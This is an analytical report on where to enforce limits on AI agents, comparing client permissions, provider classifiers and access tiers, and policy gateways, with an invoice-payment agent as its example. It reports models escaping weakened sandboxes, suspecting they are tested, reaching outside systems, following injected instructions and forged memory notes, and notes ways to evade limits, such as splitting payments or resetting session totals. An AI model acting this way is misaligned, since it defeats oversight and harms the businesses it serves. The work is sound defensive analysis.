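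Another remedy is to let a model answer the permission prompt. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning harmful steps that nobody asked for, before they run. It also wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 100 out of 10,000 actions were overeager, the classifier would miss 17 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore treats it as one defence inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

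OpenAI's reviewer considers only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustration based on internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The user therefore had to answer three questions instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. On synthetic test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's 83% because the two companies used different tests. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees, and they report that testers misled the reviewer.

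Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This approach can be sensible when a mistake is easy to undo, as it often is with code under version control. It is a poor fit for payments, because the money may be gone by the time the bookkeeper notices something odd.

Anthropic concludes that an agent needs stronger isolation when its user is less able to judge what it is about to do. Developers can usually read a shell command, but office workers often can't. A bookkeeper, however, knows the suppliers better than a developer does, and could judge a payment if the approval prompt showed the supplier, the invoice number, the amount and any change in bank details. The invoice agent should therefore ask only about unusual payments, in terms the bookkeeper uses. Even then, an attacker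 may deceive the bookkeeper into requesting the harmful payment. The objection that users tire of approval prompts applies mainly to the decisions a company leaves to them, because deny rules and sandboxes don't depend on a person's attention.

### AgentBound and AgentWall

Two research systems add checks on the user's machine without changing the model. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of local MCP servers, many of which run as ordinary programs with all of the user's rights. A server that looks up places on a map could also read the user's private keys for logging in to other computers.

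AgentBound requires each server to have a manifest, a list of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The idea comes from Android app permissions. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions within that list, such as access to one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks all other access. The server's code needs no changes.

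Somebody has to write the manifests, so the researchers had language models write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 to the servers' developers for review, and about three-quarters received no reply. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% corresponds to 17 acceptances and four rejections. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the automatic versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. That percentage overstates how good the automatic manifests are, because most servers need only a few of the 17 possible capabilities and the rest are easy to agree on. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were omissions, which would stop a server from working properly but wouldn't give it extra access.

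Bühler and colleagues also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account of each case, AgentBound stopped eight and failed to stop five. The remaining case combined several attacks, some of which it could stop. AgentBound blocked a map server that secretly switched to an attacker's address. It didn't block a time server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different, legitimate server, because every connection went to a permitted address. The invoice agent faces the same danger when it has a legitimate connection to the bank but the wrong account number. AgentBound added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and less than one millisecond on average to the operations tested.

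*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's machine between the client and its tool servers. It allows each tool call, denies it, or asks the user to decide, and it keeps a log that doesn't depend on the client. The same program works with Claude Code and four other clients.

A script sent 14 test cases through AgentWall, and 13 produced the expected decision. The exception was a command to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall should have responded with a question, but it refused the command because a rule against deleting the entire disk matched any path that begins with a slash. In another case, the script made 35 calls within a minute, and AgentWall blocked the last five because the limit was 30. Decisions took about 0.2 milliseconds on average.

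These tests show that the program mostly follows its rules, but not how well the rules would restrain a real agent, because the tests involved neither a model nor an attacker. Aravind acknowledges that AgentWall offers less protection if the agent can act by another route, and that users under time pressure may approve unsafe actions. Moving the approval prompt out of the client therefore doesn't prevent approval fatigue.

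### Five clients, five sets of rules

An organisation that uses five clients has to maintain five sets of rules. These cannot simply be copied from one client to another, because the same word can mean different things. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, while in Codex, allowing a command also lets it run outside the sandbox. An administrator who copies a list of permitted commands from Claude Code to Codex could therefore remove the sandbox's protection without noticing.

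Even products from the same company can apply a policy differently. A managed rule that denies all shell commands in Anthropic's Claude Code also blocks them in its Cowork product, but a rule that allows them doesn't carry over. Cowork sessions on the user's machine also don't fetch the settings that administrators enter in Anthropic's online console, so administrators have to deliver their policy to the device another way.

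A company can reduce the work by approving fewer clients. It could also write its payment check once and have each client call the same script, since both Claude Code and Codex let administrators install hooks. But Codex doesn't distribute the script, so the company has to deliver and update it separately. It would also have to test that the hook covers the bank tool in every client. AgentWall offers a single rule file for several clients on one machine, but sharing rules across an organisation requires a separate layer.

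Budgets are harder to divide in this way. Suppose the company caps its agents' total payments at 50,000 dollars a day and enters that figure in each of five clients. Each client can count only its own payments, so together they could pay out 250,000 dollars a day without any exceeding its limit. Giving each client a cap of 10,000 dollars would keep the total within the company's cap, but it would stop a busy client while the others still had money left in their budgets.

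## The case for control at the model provider

All five of those clients may send their requests to the same model provider, and supporters of control at the provider base their case on this. A safeguard on the provider's computers applies to every client that uses the model, including one that a self-employed bookkeeper installed and no administrator has configured. The provider is also the only party that can retrain the model, compare requests across thousands of customers, or cut off a customer who misuses the model.

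OpenAI took this position with an unusually powerful customer, the US defence department. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes models that run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates at its own discretion. OpenAI doesn't supply versions without safety training or install models on edge devices, which are machines in the field that run a model locally. A provider can check only the requests that reach its own computers, so it would lose most of this control if it gave up hosting.

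### Training the model

A model receives text from several sources as one sequence. For the invoice agent, that sequence contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the bookkeeper's request and the suppliers' emails. An attacker can hide instructions in an email for the model to follow, which is known as prompt injection. A provider can train the model to rank the company's instructions above the bookkeeper's and to treat an email only as information. A client can add a reminder of these rules to the prompt, but it can't change how the model responds to that reminder.

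A new version of a model can behave very differently from the previous one. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer who switched models would get that improvement without changing any client settings.

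But 3.1% amounts to more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Providers have also had trouble containing their own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the systems of outside organisations during tests in 2026.

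### Classifiers and access tiers

A provider can also run classifiers on requests and responses, and give customers different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it similarly kept the strongest cyber functions for selected users.

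Fable's classifiers block tasks such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability, and most biology research. Anthropic then answers with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Access can also depend on the product. Help Net Security reports that business customers without approval for Mythos can still use it through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities.

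Access tiers are the best example of a control that only a model provider can enforce. A company can configure its client to refuse to write attack code, but someone who wants such code will choose another client. A restriction at the provider still applies to that person if the other client uses the same provider's model.

Classifiers also stop legitimate work. When Anthropic introduced the two tiers in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 said the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses as a precaution. In early testing, version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1, and Anthropic considers 5.2's safeguards equally robust. The 55% figure counts all blocks, so it doesn't show how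 many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

An invoice agent would rarely trigger these classifiers. An agent that looks for security holes in the company's own software might trigger them often, and some of its answers would then come from a model the company had never tested for the job.

The provider also decides how dangerous its model is, and the customer has to accept the result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but describes such borderline assessments as ultimately a matter of "vibes", even if most turn out well.

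### Misuse across accounts, and spending

Suppose a fraudster sends 500 companies the same invoice, doctored with hidden text. Each company receives one odd document, which its administrator may never look at. If 300 of them use the same model provider, that provider could find the text in 300 accounts, warn the customers and add the example to its training data. No single client has enough information to do this.

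A provider can also look for patterns in what one account does over time. In the attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's servers couldn't recognise the upload as theft because the attacker's credential was valid. But if the attacker had used the same account against many victims, uploads from dozens of unrelated computers might have revealed the theft. The provider could then have suspended the account, whichever client the victims were using.

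Providers are well placed to cap model charges because they set the prices. Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. A run that reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 200,000 costs 20 dollars, the invoice company's limit. In the model's optional fast mode, the same run costs 40 dollars. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the input price on three of OpenAI's newer models doubles once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. A client or gateway that estimates costs from an outdated price list will get the total wrong.

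But the company's limit applies to each run, and a run reaches the provider as a series of separate requests. The provider can add up their charges only if the client labels the requests or uses a separate key for each run. If a run uses two providers, a 20-dollar cap at each would allow it to cost 40 dollars. A cap on model charges also does not limit the payments an agent makes, since it could pay out 50,000 dollars in a run that costs two dollars in tokens.

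### How often attacks still succeed

Providers and security firms measure resistance to prompt injection by attacking a model repeatedly and counting the successes. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. When they could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to earlier results, the rate rose to 5–6%.

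Newer figures come from a different Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) puts an attacker's chance of success against Opus 5 at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the invoice agent uses two providers, its resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on which model reads the email.

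Results also depend on how an agent works. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found low failure rates for direct attacks but higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which supply nearly all of an invoice agent's information.

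The best result so far is for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also see which defences a provider has built and try other attacks.

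Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports prompt-injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. But in tests of coding and computer use without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Resisting instructions in a stranger's email and refusing a harmful request from the user are different skills, and a new model may improve at one while getting worse at the other.

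These rates are low enough to be useful, but a payment system needs stronger protection because an attacker can easily send another email. If 1,000 fraudsters each made 15 attempts and the 2.0% figure held outside the laboratory, about 20 of them would succeed. A rule in ordinary code against payments above 5,000 dollars would apply the same way on every attempt.

All these figures also cover only attacks that come from someone other than the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions.

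Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, so they did not flag an instruction that the user had typed. Only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the agent from carrying it out.

### A study of conflicting instructions

Attack benchmarks measure whether hostile instructions succeed, but they don't explain how a model chooses between conflicting instructions. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) examined that choice using harmless file-deletion tasks. The agent could delete files, and its stored memory contained a note with an instruction to preserve a certain folder. A forged note falsely claimed authority and called for deletion. The system prompt instructed the agent to consult its memory and did not prohibit deletion.

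The main test used 50 differently worded prompts on 29 model endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model), for 14,294 trials in total. The failure rate depends on which delete calls count as failures. Leong had decided beforehand to count only those whose target contained the protected folder's path, which gave an average of 1.21%. That rule missed calls to delete a parent folder, which would also have removed the protected folder. Including them raises the average to 12.9% (95% interval 6.6% to 20.1%), and counting every delete call raises it to 20.2%.

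Leong chose the wider rule after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for caution. Even so, 12.9% is the more useful figure for this purpose, because a company loses the folder whether the agent deletes it directly or deletes the folder above it.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported only the 1.21% figure. The October revision warns readers not to cite that version for its headline results. It also withdraws the claim that models recognize forged authority and act on it anyway. A keyword search had seemed to find such recognition in 98.7% of one model's responses, but most of the phrases it matched meant the opposite. Two judges blind to the test condition found recognition in at most one of 150 responses.

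In another test, all ten endpoints carried out a casual deletion request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. A separate experiment with 15 models used a stricter system prompt, which granted read-only access and expressly prohibited deletion. The models called the delete tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. That experiment also used different prompts, so the stricter wording can't explain the whole difference, but Leong found throughout that failures were common under permissive instructions and rare under restrictive ones. Much of the protection therefore came from a clear rule, which the deploying organisation has to write.

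Leong chose the models by availability and reached the commercial ones through a gateway whose labels don't prove which version answered, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular product. The comparison between scoring rules is more reliable because it uses the same trials for every rule.

Leong concludes that a limit that must hold whatever the model does has to be enforced outside the model. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) shares Anthropic's view that training improves a model's judgement without constraining its actions. Fokou sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to a separate checkpoint, which blocked 98.9%. Because Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, the test can't show how often good training would have prevented the attacker from taking control. A provider can fairly reply that judgement and constraint catch different mistakes. A well-trained model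 may detect a forged invoice for 3,200 dollars that a payment limit would let through.

### What the provider can't observe

The provider doesn't know the company's rules unless the company sends them. A provider could let customers store limits as code and check each proposed tool call before returning it to the client. This would work for a fixed amount such as the 5,000-dollar limit, but less well for the list of approved suppliers or the record of paid invoices, because the company would have to keep sending updated copies to every provider it uses.

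Even then, the provider could check only its own model's proposals. If one provider's model reads the supplier's email and the other provider's model proposes the payment, the second provider may receive only a short summary with the wrong account number, without the hidden instruction that caused the error.

Limits on data storage make it harder for a provider to compare requests across customers. The provider can run a classifier on each request as it arrives and then discard the request, so a contract or law against keeping data needn't prevent that check. But finding the same doctored invoice in 300 accounts requires some record of earlier requests. Providers could keep a short fingerprint of suspicious text instead of the full text, but a fraudster who rewords each invoice would defeat an exact match. A company that handles confidential records may have to choose between keeping its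 data private and benefiting from what the provider learns from other customers.

Most of these controls don't work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that runs one on its own computers never contacts the developer, so the developer can't apply a classifier, cap spending or close an account. The developer's training remains, but whoever runs the model can retrain it. Supporters of provider control can answer that a hosted model's safeguards still protect everyone who uses it, and that the most dangerous capabilities may be available only from providers that host their models. That does little to help a company that wants one set of rules for all its agents, including those on open-weight models.

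### OpenAI, Cursor and the withdrawal of access

A provider can withdraw access to stop misuse that no classifier has caught. This power also makes every client and deploying organisation dependent on the provider's decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw access from Cursor, a popular coding client that lets developers choose between models from several companies.

SpaceX, which also owns the model developer xAI, had just bought Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and pointed to earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It proposed to end access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and to supply no future models in the meantime. It also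 cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, which it had not yet released.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) gives a commercial explanation, in which model access becomes a way to compete and OpenAI's own client, Codex, benefits. The two explanations are compatible, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. A provider that sells a client has an interest in weakening rival clients even when its safety concerns are sincere.

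The cutoff planned for 12 November never happened. OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the client, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement includes stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that neither company has explained what these protections are. Customers therefore can't judge whether the dispute made the client safer or what might lead to another one.

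Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). A client that supports several providers gives its users some protection against losing one, as long as their safeguards don't depend on that provider.

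Routine retirement of old models creates a similar problem even when there is no dispute. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice before shutting down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026. After that date, requests for those models return an error and are not automatically sent to a replacement. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working the same day. A company that had taught a fine-tuned GPT-5 which invoices to query would lose that training along with the model. Microsoft argues that companies should keep authority over their agents. If the company did this by keeping its rules outside the provider, it would still have to test the replacement model, but the 5,000-dollar limit would apply from the first payment.

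## The case for a separate policy layer

A company can put its rules in middleware to keep them outside the provider without copying them into every client. Supporters of this arrangement want to write each rule once, apply it to every model and client, and enforce it where no hostile email can change the outcome. The invoice company would then have one copy of its 5,000-dollar limit, no matter how many clients its staff use or which provider's model proposes the payment.

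In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), calls on companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Engineers can trace conventional software's behaviour to specific code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or weights, so Nadella concludes that a provider's assurances can't relieve a company of responsibility for what the model does. He wants companies to treat every frontier model, closed or open-weight, like an employee with access to important systems who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies manage such employees by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. He argues that the controls on a model's access and actions must sit outside the model, and that an authorised person must always be able to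 stop it mid-task.

This argument is a reason to put controls outside the model, but not necessarily in a separate layer, because the client's code, the operating system and the bank's software are also outside the model. Nadella goes further and demands that each organisation decide independently what a model may do. A company can do that more easily with software it controls than with settings that each client vendor defines differently. He names no product, but his company, Microsoft, sells such tools and would profit if others followed his advice.

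Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also sells such a layer. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* agrees with Leong that a company can't rely on a model to enforce its own limits. It accepts that checks in the code of an agent or a tool are more robust, and objects only that they become hard to audit and manage when spread across many programs. The case against putting limits in the client is therefore mostly administrative. A correctly written limit in the client stops a 6,000-dollar payment as surely as the same limit in a gateway, provided the agent can't get around either. Moving the limit to a gateway may help a company with five clients and thirty tools a lot, but it does little for a company with one agent and one bank connection.

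Microsoft tested how often agents break safety rules that exist only in a prompt. It ran 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. That could mean 12 violations in 45 prompts or 16 in 60, but Microsoft also says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which points to 12 of the 45. With so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 41%, assuming the 45 attacks resemble those a company would face. Microsoft ran the test internally and published the result while introducing its own toolkit. In Leong's trials, failures became rare under strict instructions, so the rate probably depends heavily on how a company words its rules.

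### One payment through a gateway

Suppose the invoice company routes all calls to the bank through a gateway, and the agent proposes to pay a supplier $3,200. The client sends the call to the gateway, which first has to determine which agent is calling and for whom.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes how a request can carry the user's identity. An employee signs in with a company account and receives a signed token that records details such as their department. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, checks the token before the request reaches the agent and can pass those details on with later calls. In AWS's example, salespeople and finance staff use the same agent, but each can retrieve only the records their department may read. The database can enforce that restriction itself, so the gateway isn't the only checkpoint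 in AWS's design.

Next, the gateway reads the tool's name and arguments, here the supplier's account number, the amount and the invoice number. It can also act before any call. When a client requests the list of tools, AgentCore's gateway omits any that its rules would always block. The Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source middleware, scans each tool's description for hidden instructions before the model receives it.

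The gateway then evaluates its rules and allows the call, refuses it, or asks a person. A question for the bookkeeper still has to go through the client, which has the screen. A refusal can include a reason. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox in which, in one example, an agent may post to the chat service Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait and try again. But if the gateway gave the same detail when refusing a 6,000-dollar payment, the agent could get around the limit by splitting the payment in two.

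If the gateway allows the call, it adds the bank credential and forwards the request. In Strands Box, the agent holds only a placeholder for each configured key, and the gateway substitutes the real key in outgoing requests. An agent tricked into printing its keys would reveal only placeholders. As in the optional mode of *aiAuthZ*, a client without the bank key can't pay by skipping the gateway, but the gateway becomes a more valuable target because it holds the key.

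Finally, the gateway records the request, the decision and the outcome. In Microsoft's toolkit, each log entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. The bank's reply returns through the gateway, which can check it for hostile instructions before the model reads it.

### The 5,000-dollar limit in Cedar

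AgentCore's rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. If calls to the bank tool include a currency and an amount in cents, the company's limit could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay_supplier",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input.currency == "USD" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500000
};
```

A Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by the principal (who is asking), the action (here the tool) and the resource (in AgentCore, the gateway). This rule names no particular principal or resource, so it applies to every caller. It forbids every payment except those in US dollars of at most 500,000 cents, an exception set out in its last part. The gateway therefore also refuses a payment of 5,000 pounds.

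The rule can only refuse payments, and AgentCore blocks everything by default, so the company also needs a `permit` rule that lets its bookkeepers use the payment tool. If the two kinds of rule conflict, `forbid` overrides `permit` regardless of the order in which the gateway evaluates them. The finance director can therefore set the limit once, and other departments can't lift it by writing `permit` rules for their own agents, as long as they can't edit the director's rule.

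AWS distinguishes facts in the user's token, which the model can't change, from facts in the tool call, which the model writes. The model writes the amount, but the check is still sound because the gateway tests the same number it forwards to the bank. A field such as "approved by a manager" would be worthless in the same rule, since a misled model could fill it in.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. These limits make it less expressive than a general programming language, but they allow software to analyse the rules mathematically without trying every possible request. In an AWS example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an editor then restricts the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The new version is longer and looks stricter, but it lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have blocked. The analysis labels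 the new version "more permissive". It can also find rules that never apply or that allow everything, but it can't determine whether 5,000 dollars is the right limit.

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that helps companies write such rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts the rules from material such as company procedures and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict with each other and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can check which recorded calls the change would block.

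One early user, the mortgage-audit technology firm LoanLogics, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. If the language model turns one of these policies into the wrong rule, that rule could still be consistent with all the others and pass the mathematical checks, so someone has to compare the rules with the original documents.

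### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, but many limits that companies want depend on a sequence of actions, such as getting approval before acting or staying below a running total (InfoQ, 2026). Dogwood, a newer AWS language, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a transfer only if a lookup in the same session returned the destination account within the past hour.

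The invoice company could use a similar rule against emails that falsely announce a supplier's new bank details. The gateway would allow a payment only if the account number matched one that the accounting system had just returned, so it would not need to interpret the email. Even if the email misled the model, the gateway would refuse to pay the fraudster unless somebody had also entered the fraudster's account in the accounting system.

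The need to compare the accounting system's reply with the payment is one of the better arguments for a shared checkpoint. The bank can't make the comparison because it never receives the reply, and the accounting system can't because it never receives the payment. A client could, but the company would need a version of the check for each client.

AWS also shows how to make an approval valid for only one transfer. The rule allows a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the latest approval. As written, it would allow both transfers if two were sent at the same moment, because neither would have finished when the gateway evaluates them.

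### Budgets and reservations

Budgets have the same timing problem, and they also require a total across every route by which an agent can spend. Separate caps at the two providers cannot match the company's 20-dollar limit, for the same reason that separate caps in five clients cannot. Caps of 15 dollars each would allow 30 in total, while caps of 10 each would stop a run that needed 14 dollars at one provider and 2 at the other. To apply its limit correctly, the company needs a layer that counts spending at both.

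Even a shared total can fail to enforce a spending limit if several workers check it at once. Suppose a run has spent 17 of its 20 dollars, and two workers are each about to make a 2-dollar model call. Each worker calculates that its call will bring the total to 19 dollars, so both go ahead, and the run ends up costing 21. Each calculation was correct when the worker made it, but the total could change before the worker spent the money.

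A gateway can prevent this by reserving the money before the call. It allows a call only if

spent + reserved + maximum cost of this call ≤ limit

and adds that maximum to the reserved amount in the same indivisible step. For the first worker, the sum is 17 + 0 + 2 = 19, so the gateway allows the call and reserves 2 dollars. For the second, it is 17 + 2 + 2 = 21, and the gateway refuses. When the first call finishes, the gateway replaces the reservation with the actual charge.

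The gateway can calculate a call's maximum cost from the input length and a cap on the output. At Fable 5.2's standard prices, a request with 50,000 input tokens and a cap of 40,000 output tokens can cost at most $0.40 + $1.60 = $2.00. If the model writes only 10,000 tokens, the call costs $0.80 and the gateway releases the other $1.20. The run has then spent $17.80, so the second worker could try again and succeed. Reservation can delay a call that would have fit the budget, but this is usually a smaller problem than overspending.

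AgentCore can apply a similar rule to payments. In AWS's example, the gateway blocks a transfer if it would bring the session's total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. Of three transfers of 1,000 each, the first two go through and the third fails. A transfer counts towards the total as soon as the gateway authorises it, even if the payment is still in progress.

But the caller chooses the session's identifier, and according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each new session starts a new total. An attacker who controls the client can therefore reset the total at will. An email that misleads the model can't reset it while the client works correctly, because the client's code normally attaches the identifier to each request.

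A daily cap of 50,000 dollars across five clients has a more basic problem, because each session keeps its own total even when everything works. To enforce the cap, the company would need a counter shared by all its sessions, perhaps in its accounting system. Editing a rule of this kind also ends every open session, and the new sessions start with an empty history, so a change at noon resets every agent's total to zero.

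### Gateways and sidecars

Tran and colleagues propose placing a sidecar beside each agent instead of sending all traffic through one gateway. In their design, a central control plane inside the company stores the rules and distributes them to the sidecars, but is not involved in individual decisions. When an agent calls a tool, uses its memory or sends a message to another agent, its sidecar intercepts the action and sorts it by type, sensitivity and risk.

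Ordinary code handles clear-cut questions such as permissions and rate limits. A separate component handles questions of purpose, taking into account the sensitivity of the data, the user's intent and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar then allows the action, removes or changes part of it, refuses it, or asks a person.

The design borrows from Ethane, a 2007 system for company networks in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them. Tran and colleagues add rules about who may receive which information. For example, medical details may be appropriate to share with a health application but not with a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent has permission to contact both. A sidecar could check each transfer using the sender, the recipient, the task and labels attached to the data.

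Sidecars are well suited to rules about a single agent. They can check local actions that never reach a network gateway, and the failure of one sidecar stops only one agent. They are less suited to shared budgets. If the two workers in the 17-dollar run have separate sidecars, each may approve a 2-dollar call based on the same total. The sidecars would need a shared counter, which the design doesn't describe. A single gateway can keep the total itself, but several copies of the gateway would also need a shared counter. A change to the 5,000-dollar limit also takes effect immediately at a single gateway, while each sidecar enforces the old limit until it receives the new one.

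Tran and colleagues offer a reference design but report no tests of it. Strands Box, which AWS released as a developer preview for Macs in October 2026, applies some of the same ideas on one machine. It sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four local checkpoints that share one history of events. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it. AWS also suggests capping a payments service at $100 a day. Since the rule engine runs locally, two machines would presumably keep separate totals.

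Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges to Help Net Security that Strands Box requires users to trust more code than other ways of isolating an agent do, and that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the rules. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to test completely, and a system that includes interpreters for shell commands and Python is much too large for that.

A company can also combine the two approaches. Greenlight can deploy approved rules to both AgentCore's gateway and Strands Box. The gateway could then hold the bank key and check payments, while the local checkpoints control files and commands.

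### Available products and the limits of registration

AgentCore's rule-checking service launched in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It checks all traffic through AgentCore's gateways and logs each decision. A rule can also use a score from another service, such as an estimate of whether a request contains a prompt attack, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The gateway then compares the score with a threshold in ordinary code, but the result is only as reliable as the score.

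AgentCore's rules about earlier calls apply only within one AWS account and region, although supporters of a separate layer promise that a rule will apply everywhere. If a request passes through another company's software, the customer has to add code there to forward the token that links the calls.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free and was in public preview in April 2026. It accepts rules in Cedar and two other formats, so the invoice company could reuse the logic of its payment limit. Microsoft reports that checking typical rules adds less than a millisecond to a call. By Microsoft's own assessment, the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten main MCP risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, and partly covers the other three. It can't yet recognise when individually permitted calls form a harmful sequence.

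The toolkit also includes a switch, similar to the emergency brake Nadella wants, that immediately stops an agent if it breaks the rules. The toolkit has adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks. If an adapter runs inside the client, the check may share a process with the agent, an arrangement that *Governed MCP* rejects.

The open-source agentgateway, a Linux Foundation project, can carry both tool calls and model requests. The invoice company would need to route both through one gateway to enforce its payment limit and model budget there.

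Microsoft's Agent 365 does more than check tool calls. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees* (2026) describes a suite that includes Entra, Microsoft's product for digital identity and network access, and Purview, which labels the data agents create. Giving each agent an identity and listing it in a register helps a company know which agents it has and who is responsible for them. Identities also make logs more useful, because an auditor can tell which agent made a payment.

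But registering an agent doesn't control it. A registered agent that holds the bank key can pay 6,000 dollars without passing any checkpoint, and its entry in the register will look normal. If the gateway has the only key and refuses unknown callers, an unregistered agent can't pay anyone.

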